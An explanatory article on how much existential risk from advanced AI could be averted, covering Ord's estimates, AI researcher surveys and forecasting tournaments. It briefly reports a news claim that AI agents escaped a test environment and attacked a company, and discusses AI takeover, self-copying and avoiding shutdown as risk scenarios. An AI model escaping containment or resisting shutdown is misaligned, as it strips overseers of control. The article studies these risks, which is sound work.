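# How much existential risk from advanced AI could be averted: estimates of baseline risk and of the share that can be reduced

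## Baseline risk, reducible share and the reduction they give

Existential risk from advanced AI is the chance that AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's future prospects in some other way. The best-known estimate comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk from "unaligned" AI (roughly, AI whose goals conflict with human ones) at 1 in 10 over the next hundred years in his book *The Precipice* (2020). The subject was mostly academic until 2023. That year, as Ord recounts in his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, leading AI researchers signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on the same concern.

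How much existential risk from advanced AI a measure could avert depends on two numbers. The *baseline risk* is the probability of catastrophe without the measure, which might be a law, a research programme or a pause. The *reducible share* is the fraction of that probability the measure would remove. Nobody can measure either number, because no such catastrophe has happened. Researchers have surveyed people about the baseline many times but very rarely about the share, so most estimates of the risk that could be averted multiply a baseline taken from surveys by an assumed share.

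### Which catastrophe

"AI catastrophe" can refer to extinction, AI takeover or existential catastrophe. Extinction is the death of every human being. AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control against human wishes, whether or not people survive. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, or in Ord's words, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a forum post by MichaelA, lists the forms it could take on Ord's account: extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or a dystopia with no way out.

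One person can quite consistently give a different probability for each. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), published a set of guesses in 2023, and *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* lays out how they fit together:

- AI takeover: 22%.
- Most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete: 20%. Takeover accounts for 11 points of this, and other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism, for 9.
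- Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years: 46%. This is the 22% for takeover, the 9 points of death from other causes, and 15 points for everything else, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

(The middle event is a little wider than extinction, since some people might live through it.)

The reducible share also depends on which outcome is being measured. Suppose a measure made takeover impossible and did nothing else. On Christiano's numbers, it would remove all of the takeover risk, 55% of the risk that most people die (11 points of 20) and 48% of the existential risk (22 points of 46). The last two figures are too high, because the cases that avoided takeover would still face the other risks. Christiano's numbers imply another existential catastrophe in 24 points of the 78 without a takeover, or 31%. If the cases that avoided takeover faced the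 same 31% risk, total existential risk would fall from 46% to about 31%, a reduction of 15 points rather than 22. This arithmetic is not Christiano's, and his inputs are guesses, but it illustrates how much the meaning of "this would cut AI risk in half" depends on which risk is meant.

Ord's own figure has changed meaning in this way. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he says he is not claiming that AI is an extinction risk. An AI that seized control might well keep humans around, and he would still count that as an existential catastrophe. But the interview's introduction describes his 1 in 6 total for all risks as humanity's chance of "being extinguished this century".

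### The formula

The calculation itself is short:

achievable reduction = baseline risk × reducible share

residual risk = baseline risk × (1 − reducible share)

With a baseline risk of 10% and a reducible share of 40%, the measure reduces the risk by 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points, and leaves a residual risk of 6%. The 10% is the considered judgement of one person, Ord, and the 40% is invented for the example.

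In the caption to his table of risks, Ord warns that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". A threefold error in either direction puts the baseline anywhere from about 3% to 30%, so reducing the risk by the same 40% share averts anywhere from 1.3 to 12 percentage points. MichaelA thinks even a factor of three is surprisingly confident for such a question. Ord also says that he usually rounds to the nearest factor of ten. On that scale 6% still rounds to 1 in 10, so a measure could remove two fifths of the risk without changing his published estimate.

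That is a reason to estimate the share directly, from what the measure does, rather than wait for the headline probability to fall, since it can also fall when nobody has reduced the risk. Ord makes this point about climate change. Since he wrote the book, countries have cut their emissions below the path they had been on, which lowered the risk. Scientists also found that the climate was less likely to be extremely sensitive to carbon than they had feared, which showed that the risk had been lower all along. Only the first kind of change, which lowers the risk itself, belongs in a reducible share. If researchers discovered tomorrow that advanced AI systems are easy to align, the estimated risk would drop a great deal, but it would be a mistake to credit the drop to a safety programme that happened to be running.

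### Two baselines, and how to count the same effort twice

The risk "before the measure" depends on what everyone else is assumed to be doing. A *no-effort baseline* is the probability of catastrophe if nobody worked to prevent it. An *expected-effort baseline* is the probability given the precautions that people will probably take anyway. Either baseline works, as long as the reducible share is a fraction of that same baseline.

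Suppose the baseline risk is 20% if no one tries to reduce it, and the precautions people are likely to take cut it to 10%. The 10% already includes the effect of those precautions, so halving it again to 5% would count them twice.

| Calculation | Starting risk | Share removed | Reduction | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected precautions, from the no-effort baseline | 20% | 50% | 10 points | 10% |
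| A further measure, from the expected-effort baseline | 10% | 40% | 4 points | 6% |
| Expected precautions again, from the expected-effort baseline (the error) | 10% | 50% | 5 points | 5% |

The error in the last row makes the remaining risk look half as large as it is (5% instead of 10%). It also understates the effect of the precautions, which reduced the risk by 10 points, not 5. Mixing the two baselines the other way round overstates the value of new work. The further measure in the second row removes 40% of the risk left after the expected precautions, or 4 points, but applying that 40% to the original 20% would give 8 points.

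Partial double counting is harder to spot. Suppose the 10% already includes an even chance that governments sign a treaty, and the treaty would halve the risk. Then the risk must be about 13.3% without the treaty and 6.7% with it, since the second figure is half the first and the two average 10%. A campaign that made the treaty certain would reduce the risk from 10% to 6.7%. Simply halving the 10% would overstate the gain as 5 points instead of 3.3. Making a measure certain reduces the risk by less if the measure was already likely.

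### What Ord's 1 in 10 assumes

Ord's 10% is an expected-effort figure, though many people who quote it do not mention this. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he builds it from about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity fails to stay in charge of its future. The 20% is also an expected-effort estimate, so it is not the risk in a world without precautions.

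He says his total of 1 in 6 for all risks together is "not a business as usual estimate." His guess for business as usual is about 1 in 3. He expects the world to respond as the technologies mature, because the signs of their power will become impossible to ignore and there will probably be near misses. He compares the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. Humanity will probably take one out, and could take out essentially both if it responded very well. He suggests that 1 in 3 might be the better headline figure, because it is the amount of risk that could be averted. The comparison implies a reducible share of about half for the response he expects and close to all for the best response he can imagine. Both shares are off-the-cuff judgements about every existential risk at once, from engineered pandemics to asteroids.

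Ord's estimate of total risk is about 17 points higher under business as usual (1 in 3) than with the response he expects (1 in 6). If that response reduced only AI risk, business-as-usual risk from AI would be roughly 27%, which is his 10% plus the 17 points. If it didn't reduce AI risk at all, the figure would stay at 10%. If it halved AI risk, as it does total risk, the figure would be 20%, the number in the table above, which is a reasonable illustration but nothing firmer. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, also reads Ord's 10% as already allowing for significant effort, and argues that the risk with no effort to align AI would be far higher. He guesses 90% or more if a superintelligent system arrived with no alignment work behind it. That figure assumes the system arrives, so it should be compared with Ord's 20% estimate, which makes the same assumption,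 rather than his 10%.

Ord confirmed to Koehler that by business as usual he meant continuing roughly the present level of effort, rather than making none. He added that the idea is hard to pin down, since it could mean holding fixed either today's effort or today's rate of growth in effort. He prefers the estimate that allows for the effort he expects, because a probability ordinarily means a best guess at what will happen. He concedes that this estimate then depends partly on whether people follow the advice in the book that contains it. As with the treaty, some of a particular measure's effect may already be included in the 10%, and Ord does not itemise what he included.

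The scope of the figure is also unclear. MichaelA could not tell whether "unaligned AI" includes a power-hungry group using an obedient system, or AI that makes nuclear strategy less stable. Depending on the reading, a measure against misuse by people might avert none of the risk in the figure or a substantial share of it.

Ord has not replaced the number. In the 2024 talk he called the picture for AI mixed. He thought the new racing between companies was bad, the progress in governance was good, and the shift to language models was a bit of both. He said none of his estimates had moved very far. The Generalist's *Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, a later podcast episode, still gives his total as roughly 1 in 6.

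### Units, and totals against margins

A fall from 10% to 6% is a *relative* reduction of 40% and an *absolute* reduction of 4 percentage points, so advocates and critics can both describe it accurately and leave very different impressions. The relative figure is the reducible share, which does not indicate the size of the risk. Ord remarks that someone who put AI risk at 2% would not be very far from his 10%, and that the two of them should act in much the same way. That seems right about whether to act, but the amount of risk averted still depends on the baseline, since a 40% reduction removes 4 percentage points from 10% and only 0.8 from 2%.

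People use smaller units for small changes in risk. A *basis point* is one hundredth of a percentage point, and a *microdoom* is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe, so one basis point is 100 microdooms. The 4 percentage points in the example equal 400 basis points, or 40,000 microdooms. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, reports Ord's estimate that a 1% chance of extinction amounts to roughly 80 million expected deaths. By the same arithmetic, a basis point of extinction risk is about 800,000 expected deaths and a one-in-a-million chance is about 8,000, counting only people now alive. This conversion does not work for catastrophes that leave survivors, which in Ord's view may be a good part of the AI risk.

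A *total* reduction is the risk that a whole body of work removes, compared with doing none of it. A *marginal* reduction is the risk that one more unit of money or work removes, given everything already under way. If two measures each cut the remaining risk by 40%, the first lowers a 10% risk to 6% and the second lowers it to 3.6%. The second averts 2.4 percentage points where the first averted 4, and together they remove 64% of the baseline, not 80%. The marginal reduction can also be smaller than the average. If a thousand researchers together avert 10 percentage points, they avert an average of one basis point each, but the next researcher to join may avert less if the others have already done the easiest work.

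### The time horizon

Each of these estimates needs an end date. Ord's covers the hundred years to about 2120, while many survey questions use 2100 or give no date. He also dates a catastrophe by its point of no return, so an irrevocable loss of human control in 2110 would count even if nobody died until 2150.

A shift in expected timing can change what a risk figure means even if nobody changes their view of how dangerous the technology is. In 2020 Ord gave a 50% chance of smarter-than-human AI within the century. By 2026, according to Wiblin, Ord's median date for transformative AI (by which he means, among other things, AI capable of taking over the world) was 2038. The two definitions differ somewhat, and Ord does not make the calculation that follows. If the 20% risk given arrival still held, there would be a 10% chance that AI which leads to catastrophe arrives by 2038, whereas the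 original 10% covered a hundred years. Over a hundred years the new figure would be higher, up to about 18%, because Ord's range leaves at least a 10% chance that such AI takes longer to arrive.

Some of the risk may also come late. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* attributes 7 percentage points of Christiano's 22% takeover risk to cases in which the AI that humans build does not take over but builds smarter AI, and a takeover follows later. A forecast or an evaluation of a safety measure would miss these cases if it covered only the first generation of powerful systems. The reducible share depends on the end date as heavily as the baseline risk does. A measure that delayed a takeover from 2110 to 2130 would count as a complete success on Ord's horizon but as no reduction on a horizon of two centuries.

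## What AI researchers say the baseline risk is

Ord's 1 in 10 is one philosopher's judgement. The longest-running effort to collect AI researchers' judgements is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It has surveyed people who publish at the leading AI conferences four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Respondents type in their probability estimates as numbers.

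### The December 2024 survey

The newest survey results, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, more than 18 months after the participants responded. The Hungarian business publication Portfolio describes the method and main figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at any of six venues (five conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, and one journal). It received 2,052 replies (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

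In the main question on extinction, the "general question" from here on, respondents gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across this question and two other versions of it, the mean of the 1,489 answers was 18.2%. Of the respondents, 51% answered 10% or more, and 26% answered 25% or more. A quarter answered 1% or less, as Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

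The outcome in this question is broader than extinction but narrower than existential catastrophe. It includes an AI takeover that leaves people alive. It probably excludes a permanent dystopia under human rulers with obedient machines, since some humans would still be in charge, though a respondent could read the question as including it. So, as Portfolio also warns, 18% is not the researchers' estimate of the chance that everyone dies. It may also leave out some of what Ord's 10% includes.

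### The earlier surveys

In 2016 AI Impacts and its collaborators contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 352 of them (about 21%) replied. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median answers: 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance, and 5% for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. (Medians, unlike means, don't have to add up to 100%.) The survey had no separate question about extinction. Half of the respondents thought the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own improvement, was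 unlikely to be broadly correct, and 29% thought it was likely to be.

The 2022 survey drew 738 responses, a rate of 17%. AI Impacts repeated the five-outcome question, and the median for "extremely bad" was still 5%. But 48% of respondents gave that outcome at least 10%, while another 25% gave it zero. AI Impacts also asked random subsets of respondents directly about extinction. The median was 5% for the general question and 10% for a version about losing control of AI.

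AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a near-identical rerun on a much larger scale. AI Impacts invited authors from six venues, and 2,778 people replied, about 15% of those it contacted and still the largest sample of the four surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on this survey, reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. According to AI Impacts, 68% thought HLMI was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, but nearly half of those people still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

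### Four wordings and their answers

The 2023 survey best shows how wording affects the answers, because large groups answered each of its four questions about roughly the same disaster. The "control question" replaces "future AI advances" in the general question with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The "hundred-year question" adds a time limit to the general question. The mean for the five-outcome question comes from *Thousand Authors*, a set of class slides on the paper.

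| Question in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Five outcomes, supposing HLMI exists: "extremely bad" | 5% | 9% |
| General question | 5% | 16.2% |
| Control question | 10% | 19.4% |
| Hundred-year question | 5% | 14.4% |

These answers are inconsistent. Any catastrophe caused by failing to control AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI, so the control question cannot have a higher true probability than the general one. Yet it got higher answers, as it had in 2022. Different people answered each version, so no individual was being inconsistent. After the 2022 survey, AI Impacts suggested two explanations: noise, or the well-known tendency to find a specific story more likely than the broader category that contains it. Noise is a weaker explanation now that the gap has appeared again in much larger groups. Some people may also have read the control question as conditional, and answered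 how likely extinction would be *if* humans could not control the systems.

The jump in the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates the difference, though, because people answer questions like this in round numbers. Many answer 5% or 10% and hardly anyone answers 7%, so the median tends to stay at 5% until half of the respondents answer 10% or more, and then jumps to 10%. The published range for the share answering 10% or more, 37.8% to 51.4%, fits this pattern. The 51.4% must belong to the control question, because no more than half of the answers can be 10% or higher on a question with a median of 5%. If a few people in every hundred had answered 5% instead of 10% on the control question, its median would have been 5% too.

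The same caution applies to the change between 2023 and 2024. The median on the general question doubled, but the mean rose by only about an eighth, from 16.2% to 18.3%. In the pooled 2024 answers, only 51% of respondents gave an answer of 10% or more, so a very small shift of opinion could have moved the median back. Researchers seem to have become somewhat more worried, but the evidence does not show that they became twice as worried.

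The five-outcome question should have the highest answers in the table, because "extremely bad" is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment and the question is conditional on HLMI arriving, but its mean is the lowest. The format may be responsible. People who are unsure of a probability tend to drift towards an even split between the options they are given, which is 50% for a yes-or-no question but only 20% for each of five outcomes. That would raise the answers to the direct questions more than the answers to this one. The mean for this question has also changed a good deal from 14% in 2022, even though the median has stayed at 5%.

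The mean estimate was 14.4% within a hundred years and 16.2% with no time limit. If the two groups were comparable, researchers expect most of the risk to fall within a century, and both figures can be compared with Ord's hundred-year estimate with little adjustment for the difference in time frame.

### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

Answers can be far above 10% but at most 10 percentage points below it, so high answers raise the mean much more than low answers lower it. As a rough reconstruction of the 2024 answers, suppose that the 49% of respondents who answered below 10% averaged 3%, and the 25% who answered between 10% and 25% averaged 15%. The remaining 26% must then have averaged about 50% to produce the mean of 18.2%, and they would account for about 13 of those 18 percentage points. Under any plausible choice of averages for the first two groups, about a quarter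 of the respondents account for most of the mean.

An expected-value calculation needs the mean, at least if it treats the respondents as equally credible. Suppose four advisers put the risk at 1%, 5%, 15% and 55%, and each is equally likely to be the one who is right. The chance of catastrophe is then the average, 19%. The median is 10%, and it would not change if the most worried adviser raised her estimate from 55% to 95%, although the expected loss would be much larger. With the 2024 figures, a measure that removed 40% of the risk would avert 7.3 percentage points using the mean but 4 using the median, which leaves out nearly half of the expected benefit.

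That argument relies heavily on the answers being equally credible. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which reuses the 2023 data, answers to the general question ranged from 0% to 100%. An answer of 100% could be a considered view, a protest or a slip. If one respondent in fifty typed 100% without meaning it, those answers alone would contribute 2 percentage points to the mean. They would barely change the median, so the median better describes what a typical researcher thinks, but it is still the wrong number to multiply by the size of the loss. Someone who distrusts the extreme answers should give them less weight and recalculate the mean.

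### What level of precaution the answers assume

None of the four questions specifies what precautions respondents should assume. The general question does not mention safety research, regulation or a slowdown. For its questions about when HLMI will arrive, AI Impacts asks respondents to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption, but the extinction questions include no equivalent condition.

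Taken literally, the survey questions call for expected-effort baselines, like Ord's 10%, so each answer depends on an unstated forecast of the precautions the world will take. Two researchers could agree about how dangerous the technology is and still answer 5% and 30% because one expects strict regulation and the other expects none. A reader commenting on Hanania's article argues that some of the optimistic forecasts must already allow for governments banning or curbing the technology, so citing them as a reason not to regulate it would be a mistake. Other respondents may have answered instead for a world that carries on as it is.

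A later survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked the audience at a Harvard University event a version of the general question with an added parenthesis about AI development going "unimpeded", which is closer to a baseline with no further effort. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. The new wording may explain some of the gap, but the respondents had also chosen to attend an event on the subject, picked from bands instead of typing a number, and answered more than two years later. Only a survey that gave both wordings to comparable groups could show how much of the gap is due to the wording.

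Researchers' expectations about how much effort will go into reducing the risk also become outdated. The newest answers are from December 2024. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, describes two later events that could have changed them: in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, and in September the head of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down. The attack might raise a researcher's risk estimate, and the call might lower it. The 2024 respondents also disagreed about how much effort to make. According to Portfolio, 72% wanted more safety research, but respondents were split on the pace of development over the next five years: 34% were most optimistic about going faster, 34% about going slower and 29% about keeping the current speed.

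### Objections to the surveys

The most common complaint is the low response rate, which has fallen with every survey, from 21% to 17%, 15% and then 10%. If worried researchers are more likely to answer, the results will be too high, and at a response rate of 10%, even a moderate difference between those who reply and those who don't could have a large effect. For example, if the 90% who did not reply in 2024 would have averaged 9%, half the 18% average of those who did, the mean for everyone invited would be about 10%.

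In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that people underrate the surveys because they misunderstand the method. The group has some evidence against non-response bias. It limited what people could learn about the survey's contents before they decided to take part, and most of the groups of researchers it compared in 2023 had responded at similar rates. The counts also rule out the possibility that only alarmed people answer the extinction questions once they have started the survey. The three direct questions drew 2,637 answers from 2,778 respondents in 2023 and 1,489 from 1,580 in 2024. If each person saw one version, about 95% of them answered it. The majority who did not respond could still hold different opinions, because a comparison by group would miss differences within each group. A large bias is therefore possible, although nobody has found one.

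The 2024 survey's invitation list also probably underrepresents researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems, according to its paper, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. Their staff know the most about the newest systems but also have money and careers at stake, so it isn't clear whether including them would raise or lower the average. SMARTmania reports on interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research recorded with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, in which Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at around half and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. The available interviews can't settle the question, because Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and members of safety teams are overrepresented.

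A stronger objection is that the answers depend on how the questions are worded, as the surveys themselves show. In 2024, respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2042, but they put the even-chance date for automating every occupation at 2098, though the two sound almost the same. The authors say it is unclear why the gap is so large. TheZvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, criticizes the 2023 answers on similar grounds. Respondents gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after HLMI, even though HLMI by definition already does everything better than people can. He also found that the probabilities they gave for various AI abilities by 2043 could not all be correct.

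He is right that many respondents had not thought through what they were supposing, but this has a limited effect on the baseline estimate. In 2023, the mean ranged from 9% to 19.4% depending on the question's wording, a difference of about a factor of two. That is a serious error in a cost-benefit calculation, and comparable to the threefold error Ord allows for in his own figure, but the mean was far above one in a thousand under every wording.

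Round-number answers change the mean even less, though they may distort the median a lot. If a quarter of respondents answered 1% but believed 0.1%, correcting those answers would lower the mean by about 0.2 percentage points. The figure of 18.3% is still less precise than its decimal place suggests.

The paper concedes that its respondents are experts in AI, not trained forecasters, and that knowing how to build a system is a different skill from predicting its effects on the world. Forecasters with good records have mostly given lower estimates.

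### Why researchers disagree

Surveys seem to disagree partly because they define catastrophe differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk over several anonymous rounds, nearly all of whom had worked on the subject for at least two years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The definition of catastrophe included any event with more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which helps explain why these results sound far more alarming than those of AI Impacts. Such an event need not threaten humanity's future, so these percentages cannot serve as baselines for existential risk.

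Surveys can also differ because some ask about worry instead of probability. Portfolio describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. This is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about fake videos. In the 2024 survey, 83% of respondents found the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, against 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a smaller survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. In that survey, 30.4% thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible, yet nearly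 half expected AI's long-run effect to be good. "Very plausible" cannot be used as a probability in a calculation, since one person may mean 5% by it and another 60%.

Asking more respondents the same question does not necessarily add information either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the general question. The 10% figure matches the human median from December 2024. The models learned from text that people wrote, very likely including articles about these surveys, so the match probably reflects that text and is not independent support.

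Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. He asked about their familiarity with ideas from AI safety, their objections to the field and their reactions to its arguments. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a tool that people can control, and the other sees it as an agent that they may not be able to control. Overall, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. This is one of the main arguments for expecting an AI takeover, and the least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas of this kind.

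Field concludes that explaining the basic concepts better would help, which assumes that unfamiliarity causes the lack of concern. The causation could also run the other way, since people who find the subject implausible have little reason to read about it, while people who already find it frightening read a great deal. A one-time survey cannot distinguish these explanations, and 111 people is a small sample. An experiment could, by explaining the arguments to a random half of a group of researchers and then comparing the two halves' estimates. If the explanation raised estimates, part of the low end of the AI Impacts distribution would reflect unfamiliarity with the arguments, and the case for weighting every answer equally would be weaker. If estimates stayed the same, the two camps would be disagreeing about AI itself, and the 18% mean would average their views into an estimate that few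 researchers hold.

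## What forecasters say the baseline risk is, and why they disagree with researchers

Superforecasters are generalists whose earlier forecasts, mostly about politics and economics over two years or less, were unusually accurate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, asked superforecasters and specialists the same questions about human extinction. The median AI specialist's estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction was about eight times the median superforecaster's, and four months of discussion hardly changed the gap.

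### The 2022 tournament

The project, which FRI called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then argued in online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. FRI then merged the groups, let them argue again, and collected a new forecast from each person.

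FRI could not pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so it used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and specialists would answer, and the best predictors earned more. It also gave prizes for persuasive written reasoning. Participants with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower risk estimates. This would favour the low estimates if people with high scores were also more accurate about the distant future, but no one knows whether they are. Superforecasters scored higher mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, which may only mean that they belong to a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

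Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the median answers for AI:

| Outcome caused by AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: more than 10% of people die within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction: fewer than 5,000 people remain | 0.38% | 3% |

Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions, so a few of them could have shifted the figures in the right-hand column. Neither row includes a takeover that would leave most people alive.

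The two sides also disagreed about other dangers, though less than about AI, and were closest on nuclear war. The median specialist put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Participants who gave high probabilities for one danger tended to do so for the rest, so part of the disagreement seems to be about how fragile the world is in general.

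The organisers hoped that combining the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill, and adding prize money, would lead the two groups to converge on good predictions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest why the groups did not converge in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. Ideal reasoners who share their evidence should move towards each other, but people who look for evidence that confirms their views may not, especially when nobody will be able to prove them wrong for decades. In support, the paper notes that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. This pattern counts against the worried participants, but the superforecasters did not change their views either.

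Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had a simpler explanation. He thought many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and couldn't absorb them in a few months of discussion that also covered dozens of other questions. FRI could test this by giving a smaller group more time and a single subject.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Rosenberg and colleagues describe an adversarial collaboration that FRI ran in April and May 2023. In this format, people who disagree work together to find out why, and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The 11 "AI skeptics", nine superforecasters and two specialists, had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons for it. The 11 "AI concerned" participants were safety researchers and generalist researchers whom FRI expected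 to put the risk at 10% or more. FRI found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

The work lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, debated on a forum, and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks in which each person had to summarise the other's view. Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with AI risk experts, including one from DeepMind.

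Everyone forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined such a catastrophe more narrowly than Ord does, as extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. A prosperous world permanently controlled by machines would not count.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. At the end, the most worried sceptic was at 2% and the least worried concerned participant at 2.4%, so the groups still did not overlap. Much of this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of the six cited the political response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to pay attention. One of the three went from 21% to 18% after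 thinking about regulation, which the original estimate had largely left out. That person moved from something close to a no-effort baseline towards an expected-effort one, without changing their view of how dangerous the technology is.

Alexander's explanation fits the evidence poorly, because both sides could state the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. The sceptics said that extinction by 2100 would require many things to go wrong in a short time, and one concerned participant answered that survival would require many things to go right. The sceptics also stressed how hard it is to kill everybody, including people in remote places. That explains only part of the gap, because the median sceptic still put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years at only 1%, against 32% in the concerned group.

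### How much a crux could explain

Participants then looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. They and the FRI staff came up with about 250 ideas and made quick forecasts on 33. For each crux C, participants gave the probability that it would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The researchers worked out the remaining number from the rule that the two cases must average to the person's current estimate:

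P(catastrophe) = P(C) × P(catastrophe if C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(catastrophe if not C)

In one of FRI's illustrations, a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% thinks some crux has a 20% chance of happening and says they would lower their estimate to 6.2% if it did. If it didn't, which is more likely, their estimate would rise by less than five points, to (0.25 − 0.20 × 0.062) / 0.80, or 29.7%. At least half of each group had a question about as informative as this one. FRI estimates that such a question has 5–10% of the value of hearing from an oracle whether the catastrophe will happen.

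One of the best cruxes for narrowing the gap was whether, before 2030, METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would make them more concerned. The concerned group would become somewhat less worried if years went by without one. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

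For the sceptics, that small amount partly reflects arithmetic. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. FRI also asked about each crux separately, so the sceptics might move much further than any single answer suggests if several alarming findings arrived together. Popular topics of argument, such as AI's near-term effect on the economy, were weak cruxes. One of the most informative questions for each side was whether its own peers would change their minds.

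### A thousand years

The two groups agreed more than their risk estimates for 2100 suggest. The median sceptic thought there was a 90% chance that AI would outdo human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would lead to extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10 within the next thousand years.

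The concerned group's median forecast was that AI would take over from humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would need strong physical as well as mental abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people.

The thousand-year question had both a longer horizon and milder outcomes, so we can't tell which change brought the groups' estimates closer. But the end date clearly matters a great deal to a sceptic's baseline, because a sceptic who thinks AI could well ruin the world in 2600 will see almost no risk to avert before 2100.

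### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

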